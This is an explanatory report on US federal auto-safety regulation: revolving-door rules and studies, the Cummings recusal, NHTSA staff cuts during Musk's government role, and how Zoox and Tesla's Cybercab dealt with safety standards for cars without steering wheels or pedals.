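The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* (2015) explains that federal law restricts officials more for what they own now than for where they used to work. For someone who joins NHTSA from a carmaker and sells any shares in it, the main limit is a cooling-off period. For one year after leaving the company, they generally may not work on a case in which it is a party.

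Section 207 of Title 18 sets criminal limits on what officials may do after leaving government, depending on their role and seniority. Former employees may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence it about a case involving specific parties that they worked on themselves. If the case was only under their supervision during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years. For one year after leaving, senior officials, defined by their pay, also may not lobby their old agency on any subject.

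Federal post-employment bans restrict former officials' contact with the government but do not stop them from taking a job. A former NHTSA investigator could join a robotaxi company the day after leaving and advise its lawyers on how the agency makes decisions, as long as someone else communicated with the agency. The lifetime ban covers only matters involving specific parties, so it does not apply to an ordinary safety standard. An administrator who oversaw rules for automated vehicles can therefore lobby the agency on them for a manufacturer after a year.

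### NHTSA officials who joined self-driving companies

Several have taken such jobs. Shar (2018), in *Revolving Door Of Former NHTSA Big Wigs Is Unsafe For Industry*, reported a list compiled by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog:

- David Strickland, a former administrator, became counsel and spokesman for the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, whose members were Waymo, Lyft, Uber, Ford and Volvo.
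- Mark Rosekind, another former administrator, joined the robotaxi company Zoox in 2017.
- Ron Medford, once the agency's deputy head, became safety director of Google's self-driving car program, which later became Waymo.
- Paul Hemmersbaugh, a former chief counsel, went to General Motors to oversee legal and policy work on automated vehicles.
- Nat Beuse, who ran vehicle safety research, joined Uber in 2018.

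Rosekind's move best fits the critics' concern, because he led NHTSA when it published its first guidance on automated vehicles in 2016. The guidance relied on voluntary cooperation, and within about a year he was working for Zoox, which benefited from it. The timing is not evidence that he wrote the guidance with Zoox in mind. The first Trump administration kept a voluntary approach after he left.

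The hiring continued after 2018. FreightWaves' *C-suite revolving door* counted seven federal officials who moved to self-driving companies, mostly truck developers, in about a year. Elaine Chao, Trump's first transportation secretary, joined the board of Embark Trucks. The list also includes Nicole Nason and Jacqueline Glassman, who had both led NHTSA, Glassman in an acting role. They had left the agency more than a decade earlier, so their moves are weaker evidence of a link between NHTSA's decisions and later jobs.

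Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told FreightWaves that seven was a lot of people but probably not too unusual. He did not object to the moves, though as chairman he had criticized NHTSA's guidance for letting manufacturers define safety. A person can think the agency is too lenient without attributing that to its officials' career plans.

NHTSA's current administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was the agency's chief counsel during Trump's first term. Because the Senate confirmed him, his financial report is public, unlike Musk's. NHTSA's one-year cooling-off rule does not apply to earlier federal jobs, and any restriction from a private job he held before his September 2025 confirmation has expired.

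### The inspector general's 2011 review

The most thorough study of NHTSA's revolving door predates paid robotaxi rides. In February 2010, Democratic senators John Rockefeller and Mark Pryor asked the Transportation Department's inspector general whether former NHTSA officials working for carmakers could influence defect investigations. Complaints that Toyota cars accelerated without warning had drawn attention to the agency.

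The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2011) identified 40 people who had left the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for the auto industry, its law firms or related work since 1984, and 23 who had joined NHTSA from the industry since 1998.

| Office at NHTSA | Came from industry | Left for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Defects investigation | 15 | 4 |
| Vehicle safety compliance | 8 | 4 |
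| Office of the Administrator | 0 | 8 |
| All other offices | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 23 | 40 |

The inspector general's list shows that most of the 23 were engineers and safety specialists, although Consumer Watchdog later described them as auto executives who had taken top jobs at the agency. Most moves at the top were from the agency to the industry, and those who left included four administrators, two deputy administrators and two chief counsels.

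The auditors then read the files of 65 investigations, including all 19 in which a current investigator had investigated a former employer (Chrysler, Ford, Honda or Kia). Of those 19, ten ended in a recall or some other action by the manufacturer, two went on to a further stage of review before closing, five closed on evidence the auditors found reasonable, and two were still open.

The other 46 cases involved four companies, Honda, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen, that employed former NHTSA officials or used their law firms. The auditors chose these cases at random from 59. Twenty-four ended in a recall or other action by the manufacturer, 14 closed after further review, and seven closed after an initial review. In the remaining case, about sudden acceleration in 1984 Hondas, NHTSA could not find documents explaining why it had denied a petition. Former officials had written to or met with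 NHTSA in six of the 46 cases.

The auditors also interviewed 18 current investigators, at least one from each of the office's seven divisions. None could recall any pressure that had swayed a decision. The auditors compared the 19 cases with a random sample of 60 others and found no statistically significant difference in how they ended. They concluded that there was no evidence of undue influence and made no recommendations.

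The audit did find small failures. Two investigators had worked on cases involving a former employer during their cooling-off year, one in 1999 and one in 2003. The auditors could not check every employee's ethics training because NHTSA kept the records for only six years, as the rules allowed. The missing records included those of one person with a key role in the Toyota investigations.

### What the review could not detect

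The sample was too small to detect modest favoritism. About half of the 19 cases ended in action by the manufacturer. If the usual rate is also about half, then the difference between 19 cases and 60 would have to exceed this amount before a standard test called it significant:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/19 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.26

Even if investigators had been 20 percentage points less likely to act against a former employer, the comparison would probably have missed it. The comparison also did not account for how serious each defect was.

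The auditors looked only at investigations that NHTSA had opened, so a complaint that staff set aside because it concerned a friend's company would not have been in the sample.

The interviews had a similar weakness. All 18 people still worked in the office, so the auditors heard from nobody who had left, perhaps in frustration, and nobody at a carmaker. They would have learned that an investigator had gone easy on a former colleague only if the investigator had noticed it and admitted it. Only one of the 18 had dealt with former industry coworkers during an investigation.

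The review also did not address much of the public's concern about the revolving door. For the 46 cases, the auditors asked whether current investigators favored former colleagues who had gone to work for carmakers. They did not test whether those colleagues had been lenient before they left because they hoped for a job. They also did not study rulemaking, which matters most for a vehicle with no steering wheel.

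The finding is still some evidence against outright pressure from former officials, which would probably have come up in 18 interviews or left a trace in 65 files. But the review provides almost no information about self-driving companies or about a chief executive with access to the president, who would not need a former colleague at NHTSA.

### Knowledge or favors

Companies may hire regulators for their knowledge. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) calls this the "knowledge" hypothesis and contrasts it with a "quid pro quo", in which the job repays a favor the official did while in office. In one proven quid pro quo, the Air Force official Darleen Druyun went to prison for inflating the price of a contract with Boeing, which later hired her.

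Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs between 2000 and 2018. In the year after a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had left longer ago had no such effect, which suggests that current knowledge or contacts mattered. Emery and Faccio found only limited evidence that officials did favors for companies before joining them, and none that linked such favors to the most powerful officials. They concluded that knowledge was the main explanation, but companies that hired former regulators were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, usually at the government's expense.

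The study concerns contracts, whereas NHTSA mainly writes and enforces rules. Emery and Faccio cite other research that found patent examiners were more likely to get jobs at companies to which they had granted more patents.

Unlike the inspector general, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied officials who were still in government. The one-year lobbying ban applies only above a certain salary ($172,400 in 2021), so officials who want to lobby soon after leaving have a reason to stay just under it. In 33 agencies, suspiciously many employees earned just under the threshold. The researchers estimate that about half of the staff in those agencies respond to the threshold, giving up about $6,400 in pay, and that such agencies impose fewer rules and paperwork requirements. When the ban first applied to the Securities and Exchange Commission, its higher-paid lawyers became stricter.

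The researchers do not name NHTSA among their five agencies, so their result may not apply there. But it does show that officials can be lenient because they hope for a job, without any deal or phone call for an auditor to find. In their model, extending the lobbying ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, while doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would cut it by half. The researchers did not test Consumer Watchdog's stronger proposal, which would keep top safety officials out of self-driving companies for seven years.

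Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue in *Leave the Door Open* that the effect of a move between government and industry depends on the agency, the official's seniority, the new job and the time between the two jobs. Self-driving cases vary in these ways. Waymo hired Deborah Hersman, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, as its chief safety officer in 2018. At the board she had no power to grant a company an exemption or excuse it from a recall, so her expertise and reputation explain the hire better than a past favor does. If a company hires a former NHTSA administrator, either explanation could be true, and a résumé alone is not enough to tell which.

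### The Cummings recusal

Missy Cummings, who predicted in 2025 that the government's Tesla investigations would disappear, faced a conflict-of-interest dispute in 2021. That October, the Biden administration chose her as NHTSA's senior adviser for safety. She was an engineering professor at Duke University and a former Navy fighter pilot who had studied how drivers use Tesla's Autopilot and called for regulating it. The post was temporary, according to The Drive.

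Musk wrote on Twitter that the record of the government's new safety advisor was "extremely biased against Tesla". *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'* (McFarland, 2021) reported that more than 28,000 people signed a petition asking the government to review her appointment, and that she received death threats. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, called the campaign an attempt to distract from safety problems and said she had not seen other carmakers' customers behave this way.

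Cummings did have a financial conflict. She sat on the board of Veoneer, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, including lidar, a laser sensor that Musk had dismissed as unnecessary. Veoneer's annual report named Tesla as a possible competitor, according to *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt* (Hetzner, 2021). Just Auto reported that she resigned from the board effective November 1, 2021. She had also been an expert witness for the family of a man who died in a Tesla, and the family's lawyers replaced her after her government appointment, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Autopilot Critic Who Took U.S. Job Out as Trial Witness* (2021).

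NHTSA nevertheless told Cummings to stay out of anything involving Tesla. Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in 2022 that the order was private and that a Transportation Department spokesperson had confirmed it.

The department did not publicly say which rule required this. Section 208 covers financial interests, so it might have applied if she still owned Veoneer shares, but not because she had criticized Tesla. The cooling-off rule covers cases in which a former employer is a party, and Veoneer was not a party to NHTSA's Tesla investigations. The agency may have acted only to protect those investigations from accusations of bias. Autoblog (2023) attributed the order to complaints from Tesla, while Drive Tesla Canada said it was unclear whether the petition had made a difference.

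The case shows that recusal can restrict a company's critics as well as its supporters. NHTSA ordered Cummings to recuse herself even though she had left Veoneer's board, and the department confirmed the order. Musk, who still ran Tesla, decided for himself when he had a conflict, and no one has produced a record of him recusing himself. But the two served under different presidents, and an ethics lawyer could reasonably have been stricter with Cummings because her whole job was vehicle safety, while Musk's role had no formal connection with it.

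If Musk's complaints did lead to the order, the case also suggests that companies can influence a regulator without friends in the White House. In 2021, Musk was on poor terms with the Biden administration, which had left Tesla out of a White House event on electric vehicles.

NHTSA continued to pursue Tesla after Cummings's recusal. She told MPR News (2025) that her work had included studying data on driver-assistance crashes, most of them involving Teslas, so the recusal order either left her some access to the data or came after she had seen it. Those crash reports helped the agency build its case for recalling Autopilot.

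## Staff cuts at the safety agency

NHTSA lost about 30 percent of its employees between 2024 and January 2026, mostly through buyouts, and an early round of dismissals removed nearly half of a small team working on self-driving cars. Critics accused Musk of weakening the agency that investigates Tesla. But agencies unrelated to cars lost staff in the same way, and a Tesla manager thought the dismissals would hurt the company. Conflict-of-interest law would probably have allowed Musk to recommend cuts across the whole government.

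### The Office of Automation Safety

NHTSA created its Office of Automation Safety in early 2023, inside its rulemaking office. In *Automated Road Transportation Symposium (ARTS23) Keynote Address*, Carlson (2023), then the agency's acting head, listed the office's duties as developing new safety standards, processing petitions, managing exemptions and overseeing safety demonstrations. The office had three divisions, for standards, exemptions and special programs (Chasins, 2024, *Overview of Select NHTSA Activities*). Chasins, who led special programs, also described AV STEP, a proposed program to let companies deploy vehicles that do not meet the safety standards if the companies accepted reviews and conditions.

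NHTSA had set up a separate unit to investigate defects, the Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division within its Office of Defects Investigation. Losing automation staff would not by itself have stopped any of the eight investigations into Tesla that were open in early 2025, but it would have affected the people who judge whether a car without pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab, may go on the road.

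Both units were part of a recent expansion. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Capable of Regulating High-Tech Vehicles, Carlson Says*, Carlson said the agency had hired about 150 more people since January 2021, helped by money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The agency had 675 employees in 2023 and 805 in fiscal 2024, according to Laing (2025) in *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*.

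New federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, when the government can dismiss them more easily. People who move into a new position can be on probation too, according to Michigan Public's *Firing federal employees was swift. Unwinding the terminations is proving complicated* (2025), an NPR story. An office that opened in 2023 therefore probably had an unusually high share of probationary staff.

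### Counting the early departures

On February 14, 2025, about 30 NHTSA employees learned by email that they had lost their jobs, according to ZME Science, a science news site. The car news site Carscoops, citing the Financial Times, reported that DOGE gave poor performance as the reason and that the automation staff were "disproportionately affected".

Later that month, a NHTSA spokesperson said the agency had laid off 4 percent of its workforce of about 800, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (2025). The Washington Post put the loss at 70 to 80 people, or about 10 percent, but its figure included buyouts as well as firings, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency that regulates Elon Musk's Tesla*.

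In a March letter to the Senate, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) counted the two groups separately. The buyouts came through the Deferred Resignation Program, which let employees resign and stay on the payroll for several months.

| | NHTSA | Whole department |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed while on probation, by March 13 | 33 | 788 |
| Accepted the buyout, by March 12 | 27 | 1,102 |
| Total | 60 | 1,890 |
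| Share of workforce | about 7.5% | about 3.3% |

The 33 dismissals are 4 percent of 800, so the spokesperson and the Financial Times were both describing the dismissals alone. Adding the buyouts explains most of the difference from the Post's figure, but leaves 10 to 20 people unaccounted for. Later departures cannot explain the rest, because the department made its count after the Post's story. The Post may have included ordinary retirements, or people who considered the offer and then stayed.

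Some of the dismissed employees may have come back. On March 13, a federal judge in Baltimore ordered 18 agencies to temporarily reinstate dismissed probationary staff. Most put them on paid leave, but the Transportation Department said about 775 would return to active duty unless they resigned. That was nearly everyone it had dismissed, so it probably included most of the 33 from NHTSA.

The judge issued a longer-lasting order on April 1, but an appeals court suspended it on April 9, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees, Maryland v. U.S. Dept of Agriculture*. In September the appeals court ruled that the states lacked standing to sue, according to Law360's *State of Maryland v. USDA*. After April 9, the order no longer required the department to keep these employees, and the department's later staff totals do not show how many stayed.

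### From 790 employees to 545

Buyouts and early retirements reduced the agency's staff far more than the dismissals did. In July 2025, Burnett reported in the trade publication Automotive World on data given to Congress that showed NHTSA falling from 772 employees to 555 through the administration's financial incentives to leave. The Congressional Research Service gives a peak of 790 employees in 2024 and a total of 554 in January 2026. The 33 dismissals would account for only about a seventh of that drop, even if nobody who was dismissed came back.

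In February 2025, NHTSA defended the dismissals by saying that it had grown by 30 percent under President Biden and was still considerably larger than before. By January 2026, the second claim was no longer true. The workforce had reached about 800 after growing by 30 percent, so it must have started at around 615.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). Whether that is accurate depends on which jobs count as safety-critical. The March letter listed the jobs that the department protected from dismissals and buyouts, including air traffic controllers, railroad inspectors and pipeline investigators. None of the jobs on the list was specific to NHTSA, so it did not protect the agency's defect investigators and automation engineers as a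 group. Jonathan Morrison, then Trump's nominee to run the agency, insisted that it would not lose any capacity for oversight.

Duffy also said that the department would rehire in some areas if needed, according to Allwork.Space, a news site about work. NHTSA's staffing showed no sign of recovery by May 2026, when USAFacts, a nonprofit that compiles government data, counted 545 employees there. A February organization chart from NHTSA (2026) lists no one as deputy administrator, head of rulemaking or chief lawyer for vehicle safety standards, and the automation office had an acting director.

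Tighter budgets in fiscal 2026 do not fully explain the vacancies. The administration requested modest cuts to the agency's program budgets for enforcement and rulemaking, and the final amounts were lower than it requested.

| Program budget, excluding salaries | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | $19.3 million | $18.7 million | $15.7 million |
| Rulemaking | $21.2 million | $20.8 million | $17.3 million |

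The requested amounts come from NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and the other amounts come from its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Each program received about 18 percent less than in 2025. Salaries come from a separate part of the budget. NHTSA planned for 603 positions in 2026, 58 more than the number of employees it had in May.

For 2027 the administration has requested the equivalent of 544 full-time staff, down from 590. The request would move 59 jobs to the secretary's office as the department centralizes support work such as information technology, procurement and human resources. Without that move, the total would rise by 13, which is too few to return the agency to its earlier size.

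### Whether the cuts were aimed at Tesla's regulator

The technology news site Futurism called the cuts an example of Musk using his influence in the White House to benefit his businesses. *Musk’s DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency overseeing Tesla* (Condon, 2025) reports that he had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology, which gave him a motive. A former senior NHTSA official told the Financial Times that it was a clear conflict of interest for someone with a business interest to influence appointments and policy at his own regulator.

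The best evidence for this view is the cuts to the automation staff. The Post reported that three members of a team of about seven lost their jobs. If the agency had chosen 4 percent of its staff at random, a team of seven would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of losing three or more people. One of the dismissed engineers told the Post that the cuts would reduce the government's ability to understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, because very few federal employees had the expertise.

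But the agency chose probationary employees to dismiss, and several of the seven were new to the federal government. Agencies across the government did the same, and the 18 covered by the Baltimore order had dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) criticized the department's dismissals as "indiscriminate", a description that conflicts with the idea that the department singled out Tesla's regulators.

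The department's own numbers also suggest that NHTSA was not treated unusually in the first round. The Federal Aviation Administration makes the department-wide average misleading, because it has about 46,250 of the department's 57,000 employees and many of them had protected jobs. Everywhere else in the department, the dismissal rate was:

(788 − 340) ÷ (57,000 − 46,250) ≈ 4.2 percent

NHTSA lost 4.1 percent of its staff in the earlier cuts and 28 percent in the later buyouts, which was more than most agencies lost. According to Carscoops, the Department of Transportation expected 4,138 departures, including 2,137 at the Federal Aviation Administration. That leaves a loss of roughly 19 percent for the rest of the department. However, the Federal Highway Administration and the Federal Transit Administration also lost more than a quarter of their staff, and neither regulates cars. Buyouts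 are voluntary, which makes them a poor way to remove particular officials.

These comparisons do not rule out favoritism within the agency. Some probationary employees were exempt from dismissal, including military spouses. Agencies such as NHTSA could also ask the department's leaders to exempt positions for public safety, and the leaders agreed to spare some. NHTSA had grown by about 130 people in a year but dismissed only 33, so it probably kept many of its recent hires. Records of which exemptions NHTSA requested, and which ones the leaders refused, would show whether anyone could have protected the automation team but chose not to.

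The stated reason for the dismissals, poor performance, is also doubtful. Thousands of new employees across the government are unlikely to have all been performing badly at the same time, and the Baltimore judge found that the administration had probably broken the laws on mass terminations. The doubtful reason is not evidence that someone picked out the automation engineers, because a false reason given to thousands of people fits a mass firing better than a targeted one.

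### Fewer staff can mean slower approvals

An unnamed Tesla manager told the Financial Times that letting DOGE fire people in the automation office was "sheer madness" and that the company should be lobbying for more staff at NHTSA. The manager said Tesla had no hope of expanding its self-driving software or robotaxis on a large scale without a national framework for autonomous vehicles. The manager does not speak for Musk, but the argument is consistent with Musk's October 2024 call for a federal approval process, which would need federal employees to run it.

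The cuts could have helped Tesla by slowing investigations of the company, or hurt it by delaying exemptions for the car it planned to sell without a steering wheel or pedals. The dismissals in the automation office were more likely to delay exemptions than investigations.

Some former officials worried that a smaller staff could lead to weaker safety checks rather than longer waits. One told the Financial Times that the government could speed up applications to AV STEP by demanding less evidence of safety.

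Events since then give some support to each view. *G104 "Driver-Out" Readiness* (Balk, 2026), a presentation by the automation office's acting director, shows that the office received an exemption request from Zoox on June 5, 2025, and that NHTSA granted it on August 4. The cuts evidently did not prevent this quick approval, although it went to a competitor of Tesla. Four projects to adapt older safety standards to automated vehicles were still unfinished in January 2026. Enforcement continued, with NHTSA opening or upgrading more than 30 investigations in 2025, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

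### A backlog older than the cuts

NHTSA had been missing Congress's deadlines for years before the 2025 cuts, so the cuts do not explain all of its delays. In December 2024, when its staffing was near its peak, the agency had finished 38 of the 57 rules required by the surface transportation laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021.

NHTSA has attributed its delays in issuing rules partly to the time it needs for technical research. After investigating the delays, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the agency improve how it schedules projects. If poor scheduling contributed to the delays, hiring more people would not have prevented all of them. Several members of Congress have nevertheless said at hearings that the agency lacks the resources to issue rules on time.

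A smaller staff also makes the agency's priorities matter more. In its 2026 budget request, NHTSA said its rulemaking office would focus on deregulation, including replacing fuel economy rules and removing barriers to automated vehicles. The engineers and lawyers who do that work are not available for the overdue safety rules. A maker of self-driving cars could therefore benefit even with the agency understaffed, as long as the remaining employees worked on its requests first. That would help Waymo and Zoox as well as Tesla, and it would follow from the administration's published policy whether or not Musk had asked for it.

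## Vehicle standards and exemptions: Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab

Comparing Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, with Tesla is one way to test whether NHTSA favors a company. Both have built a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and federal safety standards were written for cars with all three. Zoox certified in 2022 that its vehicle met the standards, spent almost three years in dispute with NHTSA, and then asked for an exemption. In July 2026 it became the first company allowed to run such a robotaxi commercially. Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab without asking for an exemption and began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query into the certification the same day.

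### Legal routes for a car without pedals

The simplest way to comply with the standards is to keep manual controls, even if only software will drive. Waymo's current fleet has them, so the company has not needed exemptions like Zoox's, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

A manufacturer can also argue that a standard does not apply to its design. Many requirements refer to a driver, and a rule about the driver's view in a mirror arguably has no meaning in a car that nobody drives. This argument is weaker against requirements that name a piece of equipment. The brake standard, FMVSS 135, reads "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," which does not depend on who is driving. NHTSA's 2020 position on testing does not help the manufacturer either, because a requirement to have a pedal is not a test procedure.

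Section 30113 of the U.S. Code allows exemptions, and a company that cannot comply can apply for one under Part 555 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that applies on the ground of economic hardship must have made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production, which rules out Tesla. On the other three grounds, a company may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period, and the exemption lasts at most two years unless renewed.

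The exemption ground that best suits a robotaxi is equal overall safety, so NHTSA has to judge, for example, whether the car stops in as short a distance as one with a brake pedal. An applicant has to publish much of its case, answer the agency's questions and accept any conditions the agency attaches. It also has to treat its car as noncompliant, which is awkward for a company that has already certified the car as compliant.

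Finally, a company can wait for NHTSA to change the standards, or launch and hope that the agency changes them soon.

### The 2025 framework and the standards under revision

Duffy's April 2025 framework for automated vehicles made the last two routes easier. NHTSA opened its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which covers research and demonstrations under section 30114, to vehicles built in the United States; it had previously covered only imports. NHTSA credited the change when it gave Zoox the program's first exemption for an American-built vehicle that August. The agency also simplified Part 555 applications in 2025.

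More changes followed on July 30, 2026, the last day of an industry conference on automated transportation. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists them, including new guidance on Part 555 applications and an interim final rule, which an agency adopts without first completing the usual round of comments. The rule lets NHTSA's administrator extend an exemption to vehicles that a company built before the exemption took effect. Zoox benefited at once because it already had a fleet. Tesla could benefit later if it ever had to apply for an exemption.

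NHTSA also committed $5 million over three years to an expert group, organized by an SAE affiliate, that will help develop the first federal performance standards for automated driving systems. The administration wants those standards to replace differing state rules.

Rewriting the existing standards will matter more to a company that builds cars without pedals. NHTSA said in September 2026 it had begun eight rulemakings over the previous year. Some cover more than one standard, and they were at different stages when the agency listed them on July 30. The table compares that list with the standards from which NHTSA exempted Zoox.

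| Standard | Subject | Stage on July 30, 2026 | Zoox exempt from parts of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | Planned | No |
| 102 | Transmission shifting | Proposed | No |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Proposed | Yes |
| 108 | Lighting | Planned | Yes |
| 110 | Tire placards | Proposed | No |
| 111 | Mirrors and rearview display | Planned | Yes |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | Planned | No |
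| 135 | Brakes | Proposed | Yes |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | Planned | Yes |
| 205 | Window glass | Not listed | Yes |

NHTSA wrote that once the work is complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". That may be optimistic. The list leaves out the glass standard, one of the eight from which Zoox needed relief, and NHTSA had announced only an intention to act on four of the other seven. The agency must also justify each final rule well enough to survive a court challenge. It said in September that it hoped to finish the work in the coming months.

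The most important proposal for Tesla appeared on June 24, 2026. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) reports that it would remove the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control from vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. The limits on stopping distance would stay, and cars that a person can also drive would still need a brake pedal. The White House had reviewed the proposal in no more than seven weeks.

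*NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026) called the change tailor-made for the Cybercab. The change fits Zoox's vehicle just as well, because Zoox also needed relief from the brake standard. Zoox's dispute with the agency was also older.

### Zoox, from certification to exemption

Zoox began by certifying its own vehicle as compliant, as Tesla later did. On June 30, 2022, it certified that a vehicle it had built met all applicable standards, and it soon announced this in a press release, according to NHTSA (2023). In September the agency sent Zoox a special order, a formal demand for information, about the basis for the certification. Zoox (2022) replied on the deadline, November 7, and pointed out that it had told the agency of its plans that spring. In March 2023 NHTSA opened an audit query, which then covered one vehicle.

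The agency did not accept Zoox's reading of the standards. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, it found apparent violations (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox kept driving on public roads during the dispute, and the number of vehicles in the case grew to 64.

On June 5, 2025, Zoox changed course and requested an exemption in a letter to NHTSA's chief counsel. The letter, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), is the clearest public account of the disagreement. Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a car with no human driver needs certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors.

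Zoox's best argument is in a footnote to the letter. NHTSA had already accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls are not required, and Zoox thought this made the rest of the requirements ambiguous. It suggested that the agency could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation of its rules, which would have been quicker than rewriting them. Zoox understood NHTSA's position to be that the company needed an exemption. Trump had been president for more than four months by then, so this was his administration's position as well as Biden's.

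NHTSA (2025) granted the demonstration exemption 60 days later, on August 4, with conditions, including that Zoox cover the labels declaring its vehicles compliant. Zoox could carry invited members of the public, but it had said it would not collect fares through its app. NHTSA closed the audit the same day, citing the exemption, without concluding that Zoox had been right.

Zoox then applied for an exemption to run a commercial service. NHTSA's *Zoox*, a notice requesting public comment, dates the application to August 22, 2025. The agency published the notice in March 2026 and granted the exemption at the end of July, about 11 months after Zoox applied. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and lasts from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox, which had 105 vehicles, may deploy up to 2,500 a year.

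NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground of equal overall safety, but it judged only the vehicle, not the quality of its driving software. The agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to demand better performance from one in an exemption decision. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios, 2026) highlights this passage and quotes Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who said there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" toward mass deployment without evidence that the vehicles were safe.

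The agency did attach conditions, which give it some control over the software. Zoox can run only under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA may expand as the technology matures. Zoox must also keep reporting data, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. This oversight may prove necessary. In the same month as the grant, Zoox recalled its whole fleet to fix its software after one of its robotaxis struggled in heavy smoke.

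Cyclists, disability groups, road safety organizations and conservative women's groups supported Zoox's application, and transportation unions opposed it. The libertarian magazine Reason worried that being first could let Zoox capture NHTSA, and objected to the agency's promise of oversight that would evolve with Zoox's technology. That promise concerns the conditions on Zoox's own exemption, not the standards for other companies. But Reason's broader concern is fair, because NHTSA will get much of its information about such vehicles from Zoox's own reports. Zoox, like Musk's Tesla, could benefit from a close relationship with the agency.

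### Tesla's decision not to apply

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024. A year later, board chair Robyn Denholm said the car might need a steering wheel and pedals under current rules, and Musk contradicted her on November 6, 2025, according to a timeline in Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way*. NHTSA confirmed that month that Tesla had not applied for an exemption.

In April 2026, an X user asked Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, whether the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would apply to the Cybercab. He replied "No", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026). The limit applies only to exemptions, which Tesla would not need because it planned to certify the car itself.

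Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, thought the Zoox decision had made this easier. He told Axios that NHTSA had stated on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards, which removed any question about Tesla's camera-only system. But no standard covered driving performance before July either, so Tesla's certificate did not depend on the decision.

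Tesla began the Austin service with a small number of Cybercabs and told NHTSA that it planned to add vehicles and cities. The agency calls this commercial deployment. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the service was open to the public but that Tesla had not said when it would start charging fares. The certification requirement does not depend on whether Tesla charges a fare. Tesla would not have had to certify the cars for a test, but it did not describe the service as one.

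### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the audit, NHTSA estimates that 1,000 vehicles are involved. It describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls and asks how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply. Condon's (2026) article, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, ran under a headline that described regulators as unconvinced by Tesla's process. NHTSA's document is more neutral, and an audit query is not a finding that a company broke the rules.

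The agency's doubts are easier to see in the special order it sent on September 10. The order contained 21 requests, and Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* described the main ones:

- whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it;
- if it did, how removing them is consistent with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment;
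- which requirements Tesla decided were inapplicable, with a full justification for each;
- how a car without a brake pedal meets the requirement for a foot control, and how it complies without an exemption;
- any information suggesting that the car fails a standard, even from tests that Tesla considers invalid.

The questions about temporary controls suggest one way Tesla might have certified the Cybercab, though nothing public shows that it did so. Engineers could plug in a steering wheel and pedals, show that the car passes the tests, and unplug the controls before it carries passengers. Tesla would then have to explain why a car that met the standard with a pedal still meets it without one.

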